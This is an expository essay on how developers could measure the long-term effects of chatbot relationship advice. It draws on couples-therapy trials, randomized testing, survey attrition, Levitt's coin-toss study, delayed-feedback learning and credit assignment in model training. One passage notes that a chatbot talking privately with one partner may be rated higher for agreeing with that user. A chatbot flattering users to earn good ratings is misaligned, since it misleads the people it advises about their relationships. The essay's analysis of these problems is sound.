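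ines the results of many studies, William Shadish and Scott Baldwin found that couples therapy had an average effect of d = 0.84 at the end of treatment, compared with no treatment. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person does better than about 80% of untreated people. *Couple therapy in the 2020s*, a more recent review, gives a range of 70% to 80%.

The evidence on later effects is less consistent. For marriage and family interventions in general, Shadish and Baldwin found an effect of 0.65 after treatment and 0.52 at follow-up. In a later meta-analysis, McKenzie Roddy and colleagues found an effect of 0.91 on relationship satisfaction (measured as Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d) and found that couples kept their gains at long-term follow-up, as Darwiche and colleagues note. The two analyses cover different sets of studies.

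In many trials, the comparison group is put on a waiting list and gets the therapy after a few months, because it would be hard to justify making unhappy couples wait for years. This leaves researchers with no untreated group for long-term comparisons. They can still measure whether treated couples are happier than before, but not how those couples would have done without help.

Results are also weaker outside trials. Bradbury and Bodenmann combine nine studies of couples therapy in ordinary practice and find an effect size of about 0.45 to 0.50 between the start and end of treatment. About half the couples in such studies drop out. Up to 40% of couples are no longer in the distressed range at their last session, but 30% to 60% of those later relapse. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Treatment-as-Usual Couple Therapy for Military Veterans* is more encouraging. In that study, 238 people who received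 therapy at two American veterans' hospitals were more satisfied with their relationship 18 months after treatment than before it (d = 0.59), though there was no comparison group.

Short therapies can have lasting results too. Darwiche and colleagues followed Swiss parents for a year after about six sessions of therapy. For each outcome, they compared a model in which average scores stayed flat after therapy with one in which they could rise or fall steadily. The second model fitted significantly better only for the parents' reports of their children, which improved among some parents. The average quality of the romantic relationship did not detectably change after therapy.

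To see how couples differed from that average, the researchers grouped 72 couples by both partners' scores on six measures at three dates. In 45 couples, both partners were doing fairly or very well throughout the year. In seven, the man was more distressed than the woman, and in ten, the woman was more distressed. In the remaining ten, both partners reported a poor relationship but were not especially distressed as individuals. The groups differ mainly in how well couples were doing, and much less in whether they were getting better or worse. Following up with only one partner per couple would have missed the problem in some of the 17 couples where one partner was more distressed than the other.

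The OurRelationship program is closer to a chatbot because couples do most of it online. Christensen and Brian Doss based it on the integrative therapy. Each partner works alone through exercises on one main problem, and then the two have a structured conversation. A human coach calls them for about 20 minutes after each of the three stages. The whole program takes about eight hours.

Doss and colleagues tested the program on 300 distressed American couples. Relationship satisfaction rose by 0.96 standard deviations with the program and by 0.27 on the waiting list, a difference of 0.69. The couples kept their gains for 12 months. Quality of life improved by 0.67 with the program but also by 0.51 on the waiting list, as Trillingsgaard and colleagues report, so most of that improvement would probably have happened anyway.

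Trillingsgaard and colleagues then compared the program with a self-help book and reading guide among 39 Danish couples. Both groups improved. The program did better on conflict in communication and on negative aspects of the relationship, but other differences were not significant. With so few couples, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Still, like the writing exercise in the Amanda trial, the comparison shows why an interactive program should beat something cheap and simple before its developer credits the interaction.

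### Five years of marriage checkups

The Marriage Checkup is an even smaller intervention. A couple has two joint sessions, one to assess the relationship and one to receive feedback, and can repeat them every year. In the original American trial, *The Marriage Checkup*, couples who had checkups were less distressed about their relationship than the comparison group for a year and a half, but the effect was small (median d = 0.23 across follow-ups).

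Satisfaction in these trials rose after each checkup and fell back somewhat in between. On most measures it also rose shortly before the second checkup, perhaps because couples knew it was coming. Any follow-up contact may also raise satisfaction. A survey about their relationship, for example, might prompt partners to talk about it, so researchers need to send the survey to both groups.

A Danish team began a study with 233 couples, some of whom had two checkups a year apart. Nearly five years after the start, the researchers took 63 couples who had responded well and randomly assigned 32 to a third checkup and 31 to none. Over the following months, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of four measures.

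Before that third checkup, the 63 couples had kept a gain of 0.51 standard deviations on one relationship scale, but their gain on another, the Couples Satisfaction Index, was exactly zero. The first scale consists of yes-or-no questions about problems in different parts of the relationship, while the questions on the second are mostly about overall happiness. A researcher who had used only one scale would have been confident in the result, but that result would have depended on which scale they chose.

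The finding of no change over five years is hard to interpret. Couples' average satisfaction tends to decline over the years, so couples who are as happy as they were five years ago may have done better than they would have without the checkups. On the other hand, the researchers picked these couples because they had improved earlier and excluded those who had since separated or were in therapy, and both choices make the long-term results look better.

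### Do clients' ratings predict later results?

Therapy clients can give ratings similar to the thumbs up that users give AI responses. They can rate their satisfaction with therapy or the *alliance*, which is their bond with the therapist and their agreement about what the therapy is for. The alliance has been studied more. According to Bradbury and Bodenmann, a meta-analysis of 48 studies of couple and family therapy found that a stronger alliance was associated with better results (d = 0.62).

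For two groups of equal size, an effect size d converts to a correlation r with the formula r = d/√(d² + 4). Here that gives about 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in the alliance account for about 9% of the differences in results. The effect size for individual therapy is similar, at d = 0.58 across 295 studies.

A correlation of 0.30 is useful, but predictions based on it will often be wrong. If a clinic split its couples in half by strength of alliance, and half of all its couples did well, a correlation of about this size between alliance group and outcome would mean that roughly 65% of the couples with a strong alliance did well, compared with 35% of the others. A clinic that judged its therapists by alliance alone would be wrong about the outcomes of about a third of its couples.

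The correlation also does not show that a good bond causes a good result. Couples who are already improving may like their therapist more as a result, and people who easily trust a therapist may also find it easier to make up with a partner. The overall figure does not separate results at the end of therapy from results years later. A chatbot developer would most want the correlation between clients' satisfaction with their therapy and the state of their relationship several years later, but Bradbury and Bodenmann do not give one.

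How couples behave may predict their later results better than how they feel about the therapist. In Christensen's trial, couples who kept their gains for five years had been more positive and empathetic, and better at solving problems, when they discussed a conflict at the end of treatment. How negative or withdrawn they were at that point did not predict their later results. Unfortunately, therapy reduces negative experiences much more than it increases positive ones, with effect sizes of 0.57 and 0.15 in one study.

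The Amanda trial is a further reason for caution, because high ratings in it did not indicate an advantage over the writing exercise. Even if the alliance helps a clinic predict which clients are likely to improve, it may provide little evidence about whether the clinic's therapy is better than something else.

### Ratings that change the treatment

The best evidence for immediate feedback comes from a trial in which therapists could act on it. Morten Anker, Barry Duncan and Jacqueline Sparks (2009) randomly assigned 205 couples at a Norwegian family counselling clinic to ordinary couples therapy or the same therapy with feedback. In the feedback group, each partner answered a few questions at every session about how life was going and how the session had gone. The therapist and the couple saw the answers and could discuss them.

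By the end of therapy, 51% of the couples in the feedback group had recovered or reliably improved, compared with 23% in ordinary therapy. Six months later the figures were 48% and 19%, as Bradbury and Bodenmann report. Fewer couples in the feedback group had separated or divorced by then. The advantage did not shrink after therapy, whereas the chatbot's lead in the breakup trial did shrink over time.

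This shows that ratings made on the day can be useful, but their usefulness depended on how the therapists used them. When a partner reported that things were getting worse or that the session had missed the point, the therapist could ask why and try something else. The ratings served mainly to warn the therapist that this couple needed a different approach. In preference learning, by contrast, a developer uses ratings to make highly rated kinds of answer more common for everyone.

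The questions were also different, because a thumbs up rates the answer, while half of this system measures how the person is doing in life. A partner can like a session very much and still report a week later that things at home are no better. That report is a small delayed outcome, and a therapist who keeps seeing the couple can collect one every week.

In studies that tracked couples' progress, about 33% were off track after three sessions and 59% after seven. Nearly 70% of the off-track couples gained nothing from therapy, compared with 29% of the others. A therapist who learns in the third week that a couple is off track can return to an earlier exercise or ask whether both partners still want to be in therapy.

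A weakness of the trial is that its main measure of success was the same short scale that therapists discussed with their clients, so some clients in the feedback group may have learned to give encouraging answers. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the feedback group also had a lower separation rate, which did not depend on how clients answered the scale.

Later trials had mixed results. Robert Reese and colleagues (2010) tested the same approach at an American clinic and again found about twice as many successes, 65% compared with 32%. But Terje Tilden and colleagues (2020) found no clear benefit in a larger Norwegian trial of couple and family therapy, which used a different and longer feedback system. In individual therapy, the average effect of feedback is about d = 0.4. Feedback probably helps in some settings, but a clinic that adopts it should not expect to double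 its success rate.

### What carries over to a chatbot

A developer could copy most of the method. It could randomly assign willing users to two versions of a chatbot, fix the follow-up dates in advance, keep everyone in their assigned group, and record separations and satisfaction as distinct outcomes. Several follow-ups would be much better than one, because the two therapies in Christensen's trial ranked differently at three months, two years and five years.

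The developer should also expect small differences. Trials that compare one couples therapy with another seldom find that either works better. If two therapies based on different theories of relationships lead to almost the same separation rate after more than 20 sessions, then the choice between two sympathetic answers on one November evening may have no detectable effect by spring. A direct recommendation to leave could be an exception, because an answer like A can push a user towards a decision that is hard to reverse, whereas couples therapists usually try to change how partners treat each other.

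Small effects require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. That is 25 people for an effect of 0.8, 400 for 0.2, and 6,400 for 0.05, which is about the size of Amanda's extra gain in relationship satisfaction. Few therapy researchers could recruit that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. Persuading them to keep answering for several years would be harder. Christensen's team managed it with 134 couples it knew by name.

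The therapy results themselves do not transfer to chatbot advice. The couples in these trials had agreed to work on their relationship, and the researchers had excluded many of those in danger. A chatbot user may have told nobody else about the problem, and their partner may not know it exists. Even an online program such as OurRelationship gets both partners to talk to each other and gives them a human coach.

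A therapist who sees both partners also has a reason not to flatter either of them, because siding with one would damage the bond with the other, and each partner can object to a one-sided account. A chatbot talking privately with one partner has neither constraint, and the user may rate it higher for agreeing. Partners can still keep secrets from a couples therapist, however. In Christensen's trial, couples in which an affair came out during therapy were doing about as well after five years as other couples, but those in which an affair stayed secret were especially likely to divorce.

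The Norwegian feedback trial is probably the easiest to adapt for chatbots. When a user returns to ask about the same partner, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could ask what has happened since the last one and whether things at home are better or worse. If the user has followed its advice twice and reported another quarrel each time, the chatbot could recommend a counsellor instead of suggesting the same kind of talk again. It couldn't adjust its advice for a user who never comes back, and most people in the trials of AI advice had only one conversation.

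## Separating the effect of advice from everything else

If a developer asked returning users whether things at home had improved, many would say yes even if the advice had been useless. People tend to ask for help when a relationship is at its worst, and it often gets better from there. Those who follow the advice also differ from those who ignore it. To separate the effect of the advice from both patterns, the developer has to assign different advice to users at random.

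### Why people improve anyway

A satisfaction score on the evening of a quarrel reflects both the lasting state of the relationship and whatever went wrong that week. People with very low scores have usually had an unusually bad week, and a later week is likely to be more ordinary. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If the overall average stays the same and scores on two dates have a correlation of r, the expected later score is

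later score = average + r × (first score − average)

Suppose couples average 100 points with a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between November and spring scores is 0.7. If users who ask for advice average 80 in November, their expected average in spring is 100 − 0.7 × 20, or 86. This is a gain of six points, an effect size of 0.4, without any advice.

Distressed couples can improve while they wait for help. Doss, Knopp and colleagues (2020), in *Online Programs Improve Relationship Functioning for Distressed Low-Income Couples*, assigned 742 American couples to the OurRelationship program, another online program or a six-month wait. The researchers told the waiting couples not to seek other relationship help. In the first two months, these couples still improved on all five measures. Satisfaction improved by about 0.17 standard deviations and conflict by about 0.35. After six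 months, 26% of people in the waiting group had reliably improved or recovered.

The changes were also in the direction that regression to the mean predicts. The published model implies that waiting participants who began in the distressed range gained nearly two points on a 21-point satisfaction scale, while those who began above it lost about three. A developer who surveyed only distressed people would not see the loss in the other group.

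Untreated people can improve for reasons other than regression to the mean. In *Two in one*, a trial of an online program for chronic pain and depression, the waiting group improved too. The researchers suggest that people may have found other help, or benefited from tracking their symptoms and talking to staff. Time also helps after a break-up. *Selective re-partnering*, a study of separated single mothers in Germany and the UK, found that their mental health and life satisfaction fell in the year of separation and then rose steadily.

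### Why people who follow advice do better

Comparing users who followed the advice with users who didn't removes the general improvement but adds a different error. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 users to talk things over with their partner, and the advice makes no difference to anyone. Half have an approachable partner, and 70% of those couples will make up whether or not they have the talk. The other half have a difficult partner, and 30% of those couples will make up either way. The advice is easier to follow with an approachable partner, so 80% of those users have the talk, compared with 20% of the others.

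Of the 500 users who follow the advice, 310 (62%) make up with their partner. Of the 500 who ignore it, 190 (38%) do. The advice is useless, but it appears to raise the chance of making up by 24 percentage points.

A researcher who knew which partners were approachable could compare people whose partners were similarly approachable and find that the advice had no effect. But nobody can measure everything that leads a person to act on advice. In the large British trial, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also reported better well-being than people who did not, which may reflect such unmeasured differences.

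### Randomly assigning the advice

The remedy is to randomly assign users to two versions of the chatbot that give advice differently. When someone asks whether to leave, version A might answer directly, while version B first asks about the partner's view. With enough users, the two groups will have about the same share of people who are having a bad week, have an approachable partner or are in a relationship that is already ending. Both groups will improve for the usual reasons, so any difference between them must come from the version or chance.

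The developer should assign each user to one version and keep them on it. If it assigned each conversation separately, someone who returned five times about the same partner would probably get both versions, and nobody could tell which one had affected the outcome months later. Couples are harder to handle because both partners may use the chatbot without the developer knowing they are a couple. If they get different versions, each version affects both people and the measured difference between versions shrinks.

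The follow-up analysis should be by intention-to-treat, so it includes users who ignored the advice. Comparing only those who followed version A's advice with those who followed version B's would repeat the earlier error. If B's gentler suggestions persuade more people with difficult partners to try a talk, the users who follow B's advice will have worse prospects than those who follow A's, and B could appear worse even if it is the better version.

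Comparing everyone shows a developer how releasing one version instead of the other affects users as a whole. It does not show how much the advice helps a person who acts on it. Many users would do the same thing under either version, so the average difference will be smaller than the effect on those whose behaviour changed.

### How many users a trial needs

The rule of roughly 16/d² people per group comes from the size of chance errors. With n people in each group, the typical chance error in the difference between the groups is √(2/n) standard deviations. By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as significant if the difference is more than 1.96 times this error. For 80% of trials to pass that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 errors above it, so d must equal 2.80 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives

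n per group ≈ 15.7/d²

The trials by Luettgau and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planning for effects of 0.2 or less. The table assumes the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Effect on those affected (d) | Share of users affected | Average effect (d) | Replies needed per group | Users per group if half reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All | 0.2 | 390 | 780 |
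| 0.1 | All | 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 | One in five | 0.02 | 39,200 | 78,400 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a trial comparing two sensible versions of a chatbot. If only a fifth of users act differently because of the version they got, the average effect is a fifth as large and the trial needs 25 times as many people. The share may be even smaller than a fifth. When Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to participants' personal details, the share who said they had followed its advice rose only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

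A company that could recruit the 157,000 users in the last row would still have to decide whether an average effect of 0.02 matters. It could matter if a few users gained or lost a great deal. A company that cares about rare harms should also count them directly, because they may not show up in an average.

### When the missing users are different

If half the people invited don't reply, inviting twice as many makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't correct for differences between those who reply and those who don't. Suppose 1,000 users have the same version and 200 of them (20%) have separated by spring. If 40% of the separated users and 60% of the others answer the survey, the developer gets 80 replies from separated users and 480 from the rest. The separation rate among those who reply is 80/560, or about 14%. Inviting 2,000 users would double both counts and leave the rate at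 14%.

If separated users are equally reluctant to reply under both versions, both surveys show 14% and the developer correctly concludes that the versions don't differ. But the version itself can change who replies. Suppose version A assures people that they were right to leave, which makes its separated users as willing to reply as everyone else. A's survey then shows the true 20% while B's still shows 14%, so A appears to cause more breakups even though the true rate is the same under both.

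Researchers can calculate how wrong the result could be. In the example, 440 users did not reply. The true separation rate is 8% (80/1,000) if none of them separated and 52% (520/1,000) if all of them did. These *worst-case bounds* need no assumption about why users did not reply, but here they are too wide to be very useful.

The economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds in 2009. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users reply under version A and 90 of those have separated (15%), while 500 of 1,000 reply under version B and 60 have separated (12%). If version A can only make people more willing to reply, about 100 of its 600 would not have replied under B. The researcher can't tell which 100, so she calculates both extremes. Removing 100 people who are still together leaves 90 separations among 500 (18%), and removing as many separated people as possible leaves no separations (0%). Among users who would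 reply under either version, A's separation rate is therefore between 12 points lower and 6 points higher than B's, so the survey's three-point difference could easily be due to who answered.

Getting more answers from the missing users works better than any calculation, and a small group in which nearly everyone answers can be more useful than thousands of extra survey invitations. The developer could pick 44 of the 440 missing users at random and try very hard to reach them, by phone if they have agreed to it. If it reaches all 44 and 12 have separated, it can estimate that about 120 of the 440 have. Adding the 80 it already knew about gives 200 in 1,000, which is the correct 20%.

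Doss and colleagues faced this problem in their trial, where missing answers were related to whether couples had broken up. They paid people $50 per survey in the waiting group and $25 in the programs. At the last survey, 95% of the waiting group and 83% of the program groups provided data. The higher payment may explain only part of this gap, because the programs also required hours of work. The researchers learned the relationship status of 90% of couples from the final survey. They established it for another 4% from earlier reports of a break-up and from social media profiles, which the consent form allowed them to check.

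For the remaining gaps, they used *multiple imputation*, which fills in each missing answer many times with plausible values based on the person's other answers. The spread of those values shows how uncertain the result is. Multiple imputation relies on the same assumption about missing answers as a growth curve, so it cannot correct for people who stop replying after sudden bad news.

### A coin toss for people who cannot decide

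A trial of two chatbot versions randomizes which version people use, not whether they are told to stay or leave. Finding out whether leaving makes people happier is harder, since nobody can assign people to divorce. Steven Levitt, who co-wrote *Freakonomics*, also thought the average effect of divorce was the wrong thing to measure. Forcing happily married couples apart would probably make them miserable, but knowing that wouldn't help someone who is close to leaving.

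Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, therefore recruited people who were struggling with a decision and offered them a coin toss. His website opened in January 2013 and collected data for about a year. Visitors chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?" or "Should I break up?", rated their happiness and said how likely they were to make the change. If they seemed to have made up their minds, the site pointed this out and let them leave. Those who stayed saw the result of a randomised virtual toss. Heads generally meant making the change within two months, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months.

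People made 22,511 usable tosses, including 1,686 about a break-up. Levitt emailed them surveys after two and six months. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative to receive surveys about them. Levitt got at least one follow-up answer for 84% of these participants, counting answers from the friend or relative, and for 58% of those who named nobody.

Surprisingly many people followed the coin toss. Across all decisions that offered a change, getting heads rather than tails made people 25 percentage points more likely to report two months later that they had made the change. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, the difference was 11 points.

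### From the coin to the break-up

Levitt's study is an *encouragement design*. The researcher encourages a randomly chosen group of people to do something, leaves the choice to them, and uses the encouragement to estimate the action's effect. A chatbot developer could do the same by giving all users the same suggestion to talk to their partner, then reminding a randomly chosen half of them two days later.

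Suppose 50 of every 100 people who get heads break up, compared with 34 of every 100 who get tails. The groups were alike before the toss, so about 34 in 100 would have broken up either way and 50 would have stayed either way. The remaining 16 did what the coin said, and economists call them *compliers*. If the heads group is happier on average, and the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do, the whole difference must come from those 16. The effect of breaking up on the compliers is then

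(average happiness after heads − average after tails) / (share who broke up after heads − share after tails)

The actual difference in break-up rates after six months was 15.7 percentage points, close to the invented one. Levitt's figures imply that people whose coin toss came up "break up" were about 0.42 points happier on a ten-point scale than those whose toss came up "stay". Dividing 0.42 by 0.157 gives an effect on happiness of about 2.7 points for the compliers.

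The table gives the break-up results, adjusted for people's background, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Result | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in break-ups after heads | 16.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Happiness of people who broke up, compared with people who stayed | +0.36 (0.04 to 0.67) | +0.28 (−0.10 to 0.65) |
| Estimated effect of breaking up on compliers | +0.64 (−0.96 to 2.24) | +2.70 (0.23 to 5.17) |

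The middle row shows the kind of comparison that fails with chatbot users, because people who choose to leave differ from people who choose to stay. The bottom row avoids this problem but is much less precise. After two months, the coin-based estimate is compatible with anything from a one-point loss to a two-point gain. After six months, it suggests that breaking up made undecided people happier, but the gain could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

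The lower part of that range is more believable. A gain of 2.7 points is about one standard deviation, more than the average effect of couples therapy. Levitt also estimated separate six-month effects for 20 different decisions, and only quitting a job and breaking up reached significance, when about one in 20 would by chance alone. Other answers give the break-up result some support, since compliers who left were also more likely to say they had made the correct decision and were better off than six months earlier. For all important decisions together, the estimate was 2.15 points, with a narrower interval of about 0.9 to 3.4.

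Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If people on the fence judged their prospects accurately, leaving and staying should have turned out about equally well on average. He argued against the explanation that his study had attracted people who wait far too long to act, because such people should have felt much better within two months, and his participants did not.

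### What the estimate assumes

The toss was random, so the heads and tails groups were alike at the start. The calculation also requires the toss to affect happiness only through the decision. That could fail if someone whose toss came up "leave" stayed and then felt like a coward. Because the formula divides by 0.157, if the result of the toss itself changed average happiness by 0.1 points, the estimate for compliers would be off by about 0.64.

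Another necessary assumption is that nobody does the opposite of the coin's result because of that result. Some people toss a coin to find out which result they are hoping for. A person breaks this assumption if they see "break up", feel dread and decide to stay, but would have left if the result had been "stay".

Missing answers are also a concern, since fewer than half of the usable tosses led to a completed survey after six months. Levitt used the friends' reports to check who had gone missing and found that, for important decisions, 75% of people who had followed the coin answered the six-month survey, compared with 68% of those who had not. He calculates that this difference could account for 25% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour at six months. Missing answers would bias the happiness estimate most if happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy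 people after tails, but he found no clear sign of that for important decisions.

The result describes only people who let the coin decide, not everyone who tossed one, as the World Economic Forum (2016) pointed out. Most participants came to the study through media connected with *Freakonomics*, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. They had been struggling with the decision, unlike a user who has been furious for two hours about a cancelled weekend. Levitt surveyed the friends of people who broke up but not the partners they left.

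A developer who used the same method with a chatbot would need an encouragement that changes what many people do. In the British trial, adding personal details raised the share of people who followed the advice by only about four percentage points, so the formula would multiply any error by about 25. Personal details could also make users feel better understood whether or not they follow the advice, which would break the assumption that the encouragement affects outcomes only by changing what people do. Comparing users by the group they were assigned to is safer because it requires neither of the two assumptions about how people respond to the coin.

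### The ethics of random advice

Random assignment is easiest to defend when informed people disagree about which version is better, a condition medical researchers call *equipoise*. A developer could reasonably vary how many questions the chatbot asks before giving an opinion, how directly it answers, or how early it suggests a counsellor. The developer should not randomly tell people to leave or stay, or withhold safety information from half of them. Levitt's participants knew that a coin was choosing and that they could ignore it, but a chatbot user who hears "you should leave" will assume that the chatbot has considered their situation.

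Luettgau and colleagues did not try to vary how serious people's problems were or how much was at stake, which they thought would be ethically very difficult. They also trained a separate model to check each reply before participants saw it. It blocked and replaced potentially harmful messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. Both groups in a relationship trial should have this kind of protection, even though it makes the versions they receive slightly more alike.

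Consent is more controversial. Companies routinely test versions of their products on users who have agreed only to general terms of service. The case for testing advice this way is that developers change their chatbots' behaviour anyway, and releasing a new version to everyone without measuring the results is no safer than giving it to half of them. However, a trial that follows people's relationships for months collects intimate information for research, which may matter a great deal to someone in the middle of a break-up. Users should explicitly agree to take part and be able to leave at any time.

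People can give explicit consent without knowing exactly what is being compared. Levitt told participants that they were in an experiment on decision-making but made its aim hard to guess, so that they would not adjust their answers to suit him. A developer could tell users that it is comparing two ways of giving advice and explain the difference at the end. Some users would refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone, but that is better than enrolling people without asking. A user's partner cannot consent to a private conversation, which is another reason to test only versions that are defensible for both people.

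Users at risk of violence should not take part. Doss and colleagues asked each partner separately whether, in the past six months, the other had choked them, beaten them up, threatened them with a gun or knife, or forced them to have sex. They also excluded couples if either person was at least "quite afraid" of being hurt in an argument, and gave details of services such as the National Domestic Violence Hotline to people who reported violence. Of the 4,417 people who were first in their couple to complete the screening, 671 (15%) reported violence or fear that ruled them out. Trillingsgaard and colleagues also excluded people with moderate or severe suicidal thoughts.

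A chatbot developer should ask these questions before assigning anyone to a version. Suppose each group of 1,000 contains 50 people with a violent partner, and version B uncovers 40 of them because it asks more questions, while version A uncovers 10. Removing those people from the results would leave 40 endangered users in A's group and only 10 in B's, so B would look better partly because more of its worst cases had been removed. Anyone who reveals violence later should immediately get the same safety-focused help under either version. If they agree to remain in the study, the analysis should still count them in their original group.

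## Learning when feedback arrives late

Even if every user took part in a trial and accurately reported how things had gone, the developer would get the results months after the chatbot gave its advice. By then the chatbot would have advised many thousands of other people without that information, and the developer would probably have released a new version. Better surveys would not solve either problem, because both come from the delay.

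### What waiting costs

Researchers study delayed feedback using the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A program repeatedly chooses one of several options, receives the reward for that option only, and uses it to improve later choices. For a chatbot, the options could be two ways of responding to a user who describes a quarrel, A and B, and the reward could be 1 if the user is better off six months later and 0 if not. The program has to try both to find out which is better, but it earns less on average each time it tries the worse one. Its *regret* is the total reward it would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus the total it earned.

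Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay can add to the regret. If each option has fixed odds of success, which researchers call the *stochastic* case, delay adds a limited amount:

expected regret ≤ expected regret without delay + sum over all options of Δ_i × G_i

Here Δ_i is how much worse option i is, on average, than the best option. G_i is the expected value of the largest number of results for option i that the program is waiting for at any one time.

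Suppose the chatbot answers 100 quarrels a day, each result arrives after 180 days, and 55 in 100 users do well after B, compared with 50 in 100 after A. At most 18,000 results are pending at any time, so the delay leads to at most 0.05 × 18,000, or 900, fewer good outcomes. That matters to the people affected, but the maximum stays the same however many years the chatbot runs. Because the odds never change, every result for A is equally informative, and the program can use results in any order.

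The *adversarial* case assumes nothing about the odds, so what works can change at any time and in the least convenient way. The guarantee is then

expected regret ≤ (G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

where n is the number of choices, f(n) is the limit on regret after n choices without delay, and G is the largest number of results outstanding at once across all options (again an expected value). To achieve this, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the program side by side, and each copy waits for the result of its last choice before making another. With 18,000 results outstanding, that takes 18,001 copies, and over ten years each copy would learn from only about 20 quarrels. For many programs f(n) grows in proportion to √n. Delay then multiplies the limit by √(G + 1), which is about 134 here.

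These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues could not prove that delay in a bandit problem has to hurt performance this much. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites later work that presents an algorithm as optimal for adversarial bandits with arbitrary delays, so the factor of 134 may be far too pessimistic. Relationship advice probably lies between the two cases. Whether a calm talk helps a couple probably changes little from year to year, but who uses a chatbot, and for what, can change within months.

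The stochastic guarantee also assumes that the delay before a result arrives does not depend on the result. Relationships break this assumption because a couple can separate in the second week, but it takes six months to observe that a couple has stayed together for six months. Early data therefore include some of the separations but no results from couples who will last.

### Couples who have not separated yet

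Advertisers have a similar problem. A person who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product up to a month later, so advertisers can't tell whether someone who hasn't bought yet ever will. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) uses one model to predict whether the person will ever buy and another to predict how long the purchase will take if they do.

Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, write the model out in full. Applied to break-ups, p is the chance that a couple will ever separate, and λ is the monthly rate at which the couples who are going to separate do so. After a months,

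chance that a couple has separated = p × (1 − e^(−λa))

chance that a couple is still together = (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The second line adds the couples who will never separate to those who will but have not yet. The researcher chooses the values of p and λ that make the observed separations and their dates most likely. Both values can depend on what is known about each person.

Suppose a developer treats separation as a failure and compares two equally good versions of a chatbot. With either version, 30% of couples will eventually separate, at a rate of 0.2 a month. The old version's 1,000 users got their advice a year ago, and the new version's 1,000 users got theirs two months ago.

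| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Months since the advice | 12 | 2 |
| Separated so far | 273 | 99 |
| Still together, so counted as successes | 727 | 901 |
| "Successes" who will separate later | 27 | 201 |

The new version shows 174 fewer separations only because it came out later. A developer who trained on these labels would reward whatever the newest version happens to do. Chapelle's model avoids this mistake by accounting for the delay. At a rate of 0.2 a month, only 33% of the eventual separations happen within two months, so 99 separations by then imply a total of about 300.

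That correction depends on knowing the rate, which is hard to learn from two months of data. If 60% of couples were going to separate at a rate of 0.09 a month, about 99 in 1,000 would also have done so by now. The developer would have to take the rate from older versions and assume that the new one has not changed it. If the new version only persuades couples to put off a break-up until summer, the model will wrongly estimate a lower risk of separation. Even in advertising, Safari and colleagues found that Chapelle's method gave unreliable estimates during the first two weeks.

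The model also assumes that a purchase is final and that nobody buys after a fixed period, which was 30 days in the original data. Neither assumption fits couples, who can separate at any time and may get back together. A developer could instead predict whether a couple will be living apart after exactly one year, but would then have to wait a year to check any of the predictions.

### One outcome and forty messages

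Suppose the chatbot writes forty messages to a user in January and the couple is doing well in June. One message may have persuaded the user to apologise, another may have insulted the partner's mother, and the rest may have made no difference. Meanwhile, the partner found a better job and a friend gave the user good advice. Working out which actions led to a later result is the problem of *credit assignment*, which AI researchers have discussed since at least 1961.

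Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. The simplest methods give the same credit to every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. One of them, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt a credit of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

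If two of four conversations end well (reward 1) and two end badly (reward 0), the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every token in the good conversations then gets a credit of +1, and every token in the bad ones gets −1. If the insult to the partner's mother came in a conversation that ended well, training makes such insults more likely. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calls this kind of reward "temporally flat" because useful questions, errors and later repairs all receive the same credit. With real couples, the developer can't form the group of four, because each couple lives through a given month only once.

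Over many conversations, insults should turn up more often in those that end badly, so the errors partly cancel out. But this takes a very large number of conversations. Suppose replacing all forty messages in a conversation with better ones would raise relationship satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, and each message contributes equally. A trial that replaced all forty would need about 400 people in each group. Replacing one message would raise satisfaction by only 0.005 standard deviations, so a trial of that change would need about 640,000 people in each group.

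Even unlimited records may not be enough to determine which advice is better if they omit information the chatbot used. Zhang proves this with an example, adapted here to couples. Suppose all users send the same message, but the chatbot also sees a stored profile that shows whether the partner is patient, and the training records leave this profile out. The chatbot tells users with patient partners to talk now and the others to wait a week, and everyone does well. It could be that talking now would have worked for everybody, while waiting would have failed with the patient partners. It could also be that waiting would have worked for everybody, while talking now would have failed with the impatient ones. The records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine which advice is better on average.

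In a simulation, a researcher can settle such questions by returning to the same moment and trying the other action. For *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated grocery wholesaler that they can restart from any morning of a 90-day quarter. If the AI buyer fails to deliver what a restaurant ordered, the restaurant orders less over the following weeks. In 323 simulated quarters with customers who reacted this way, leading models wrote down the link between their shortfalls and the falling orders in only 21%. In 4% of the quarters, they also protected all their customers within three days of noting it.

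The researchers then trained a smaller open model by letting it continue from saved mornings. In a simulated business it had not seen before, the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%, though the gain in average profit was too uncertain to rely on. The experiment shows that a model can learn from delayed consequences when it can practise on them, but the overall benefit may still be hard to establish.

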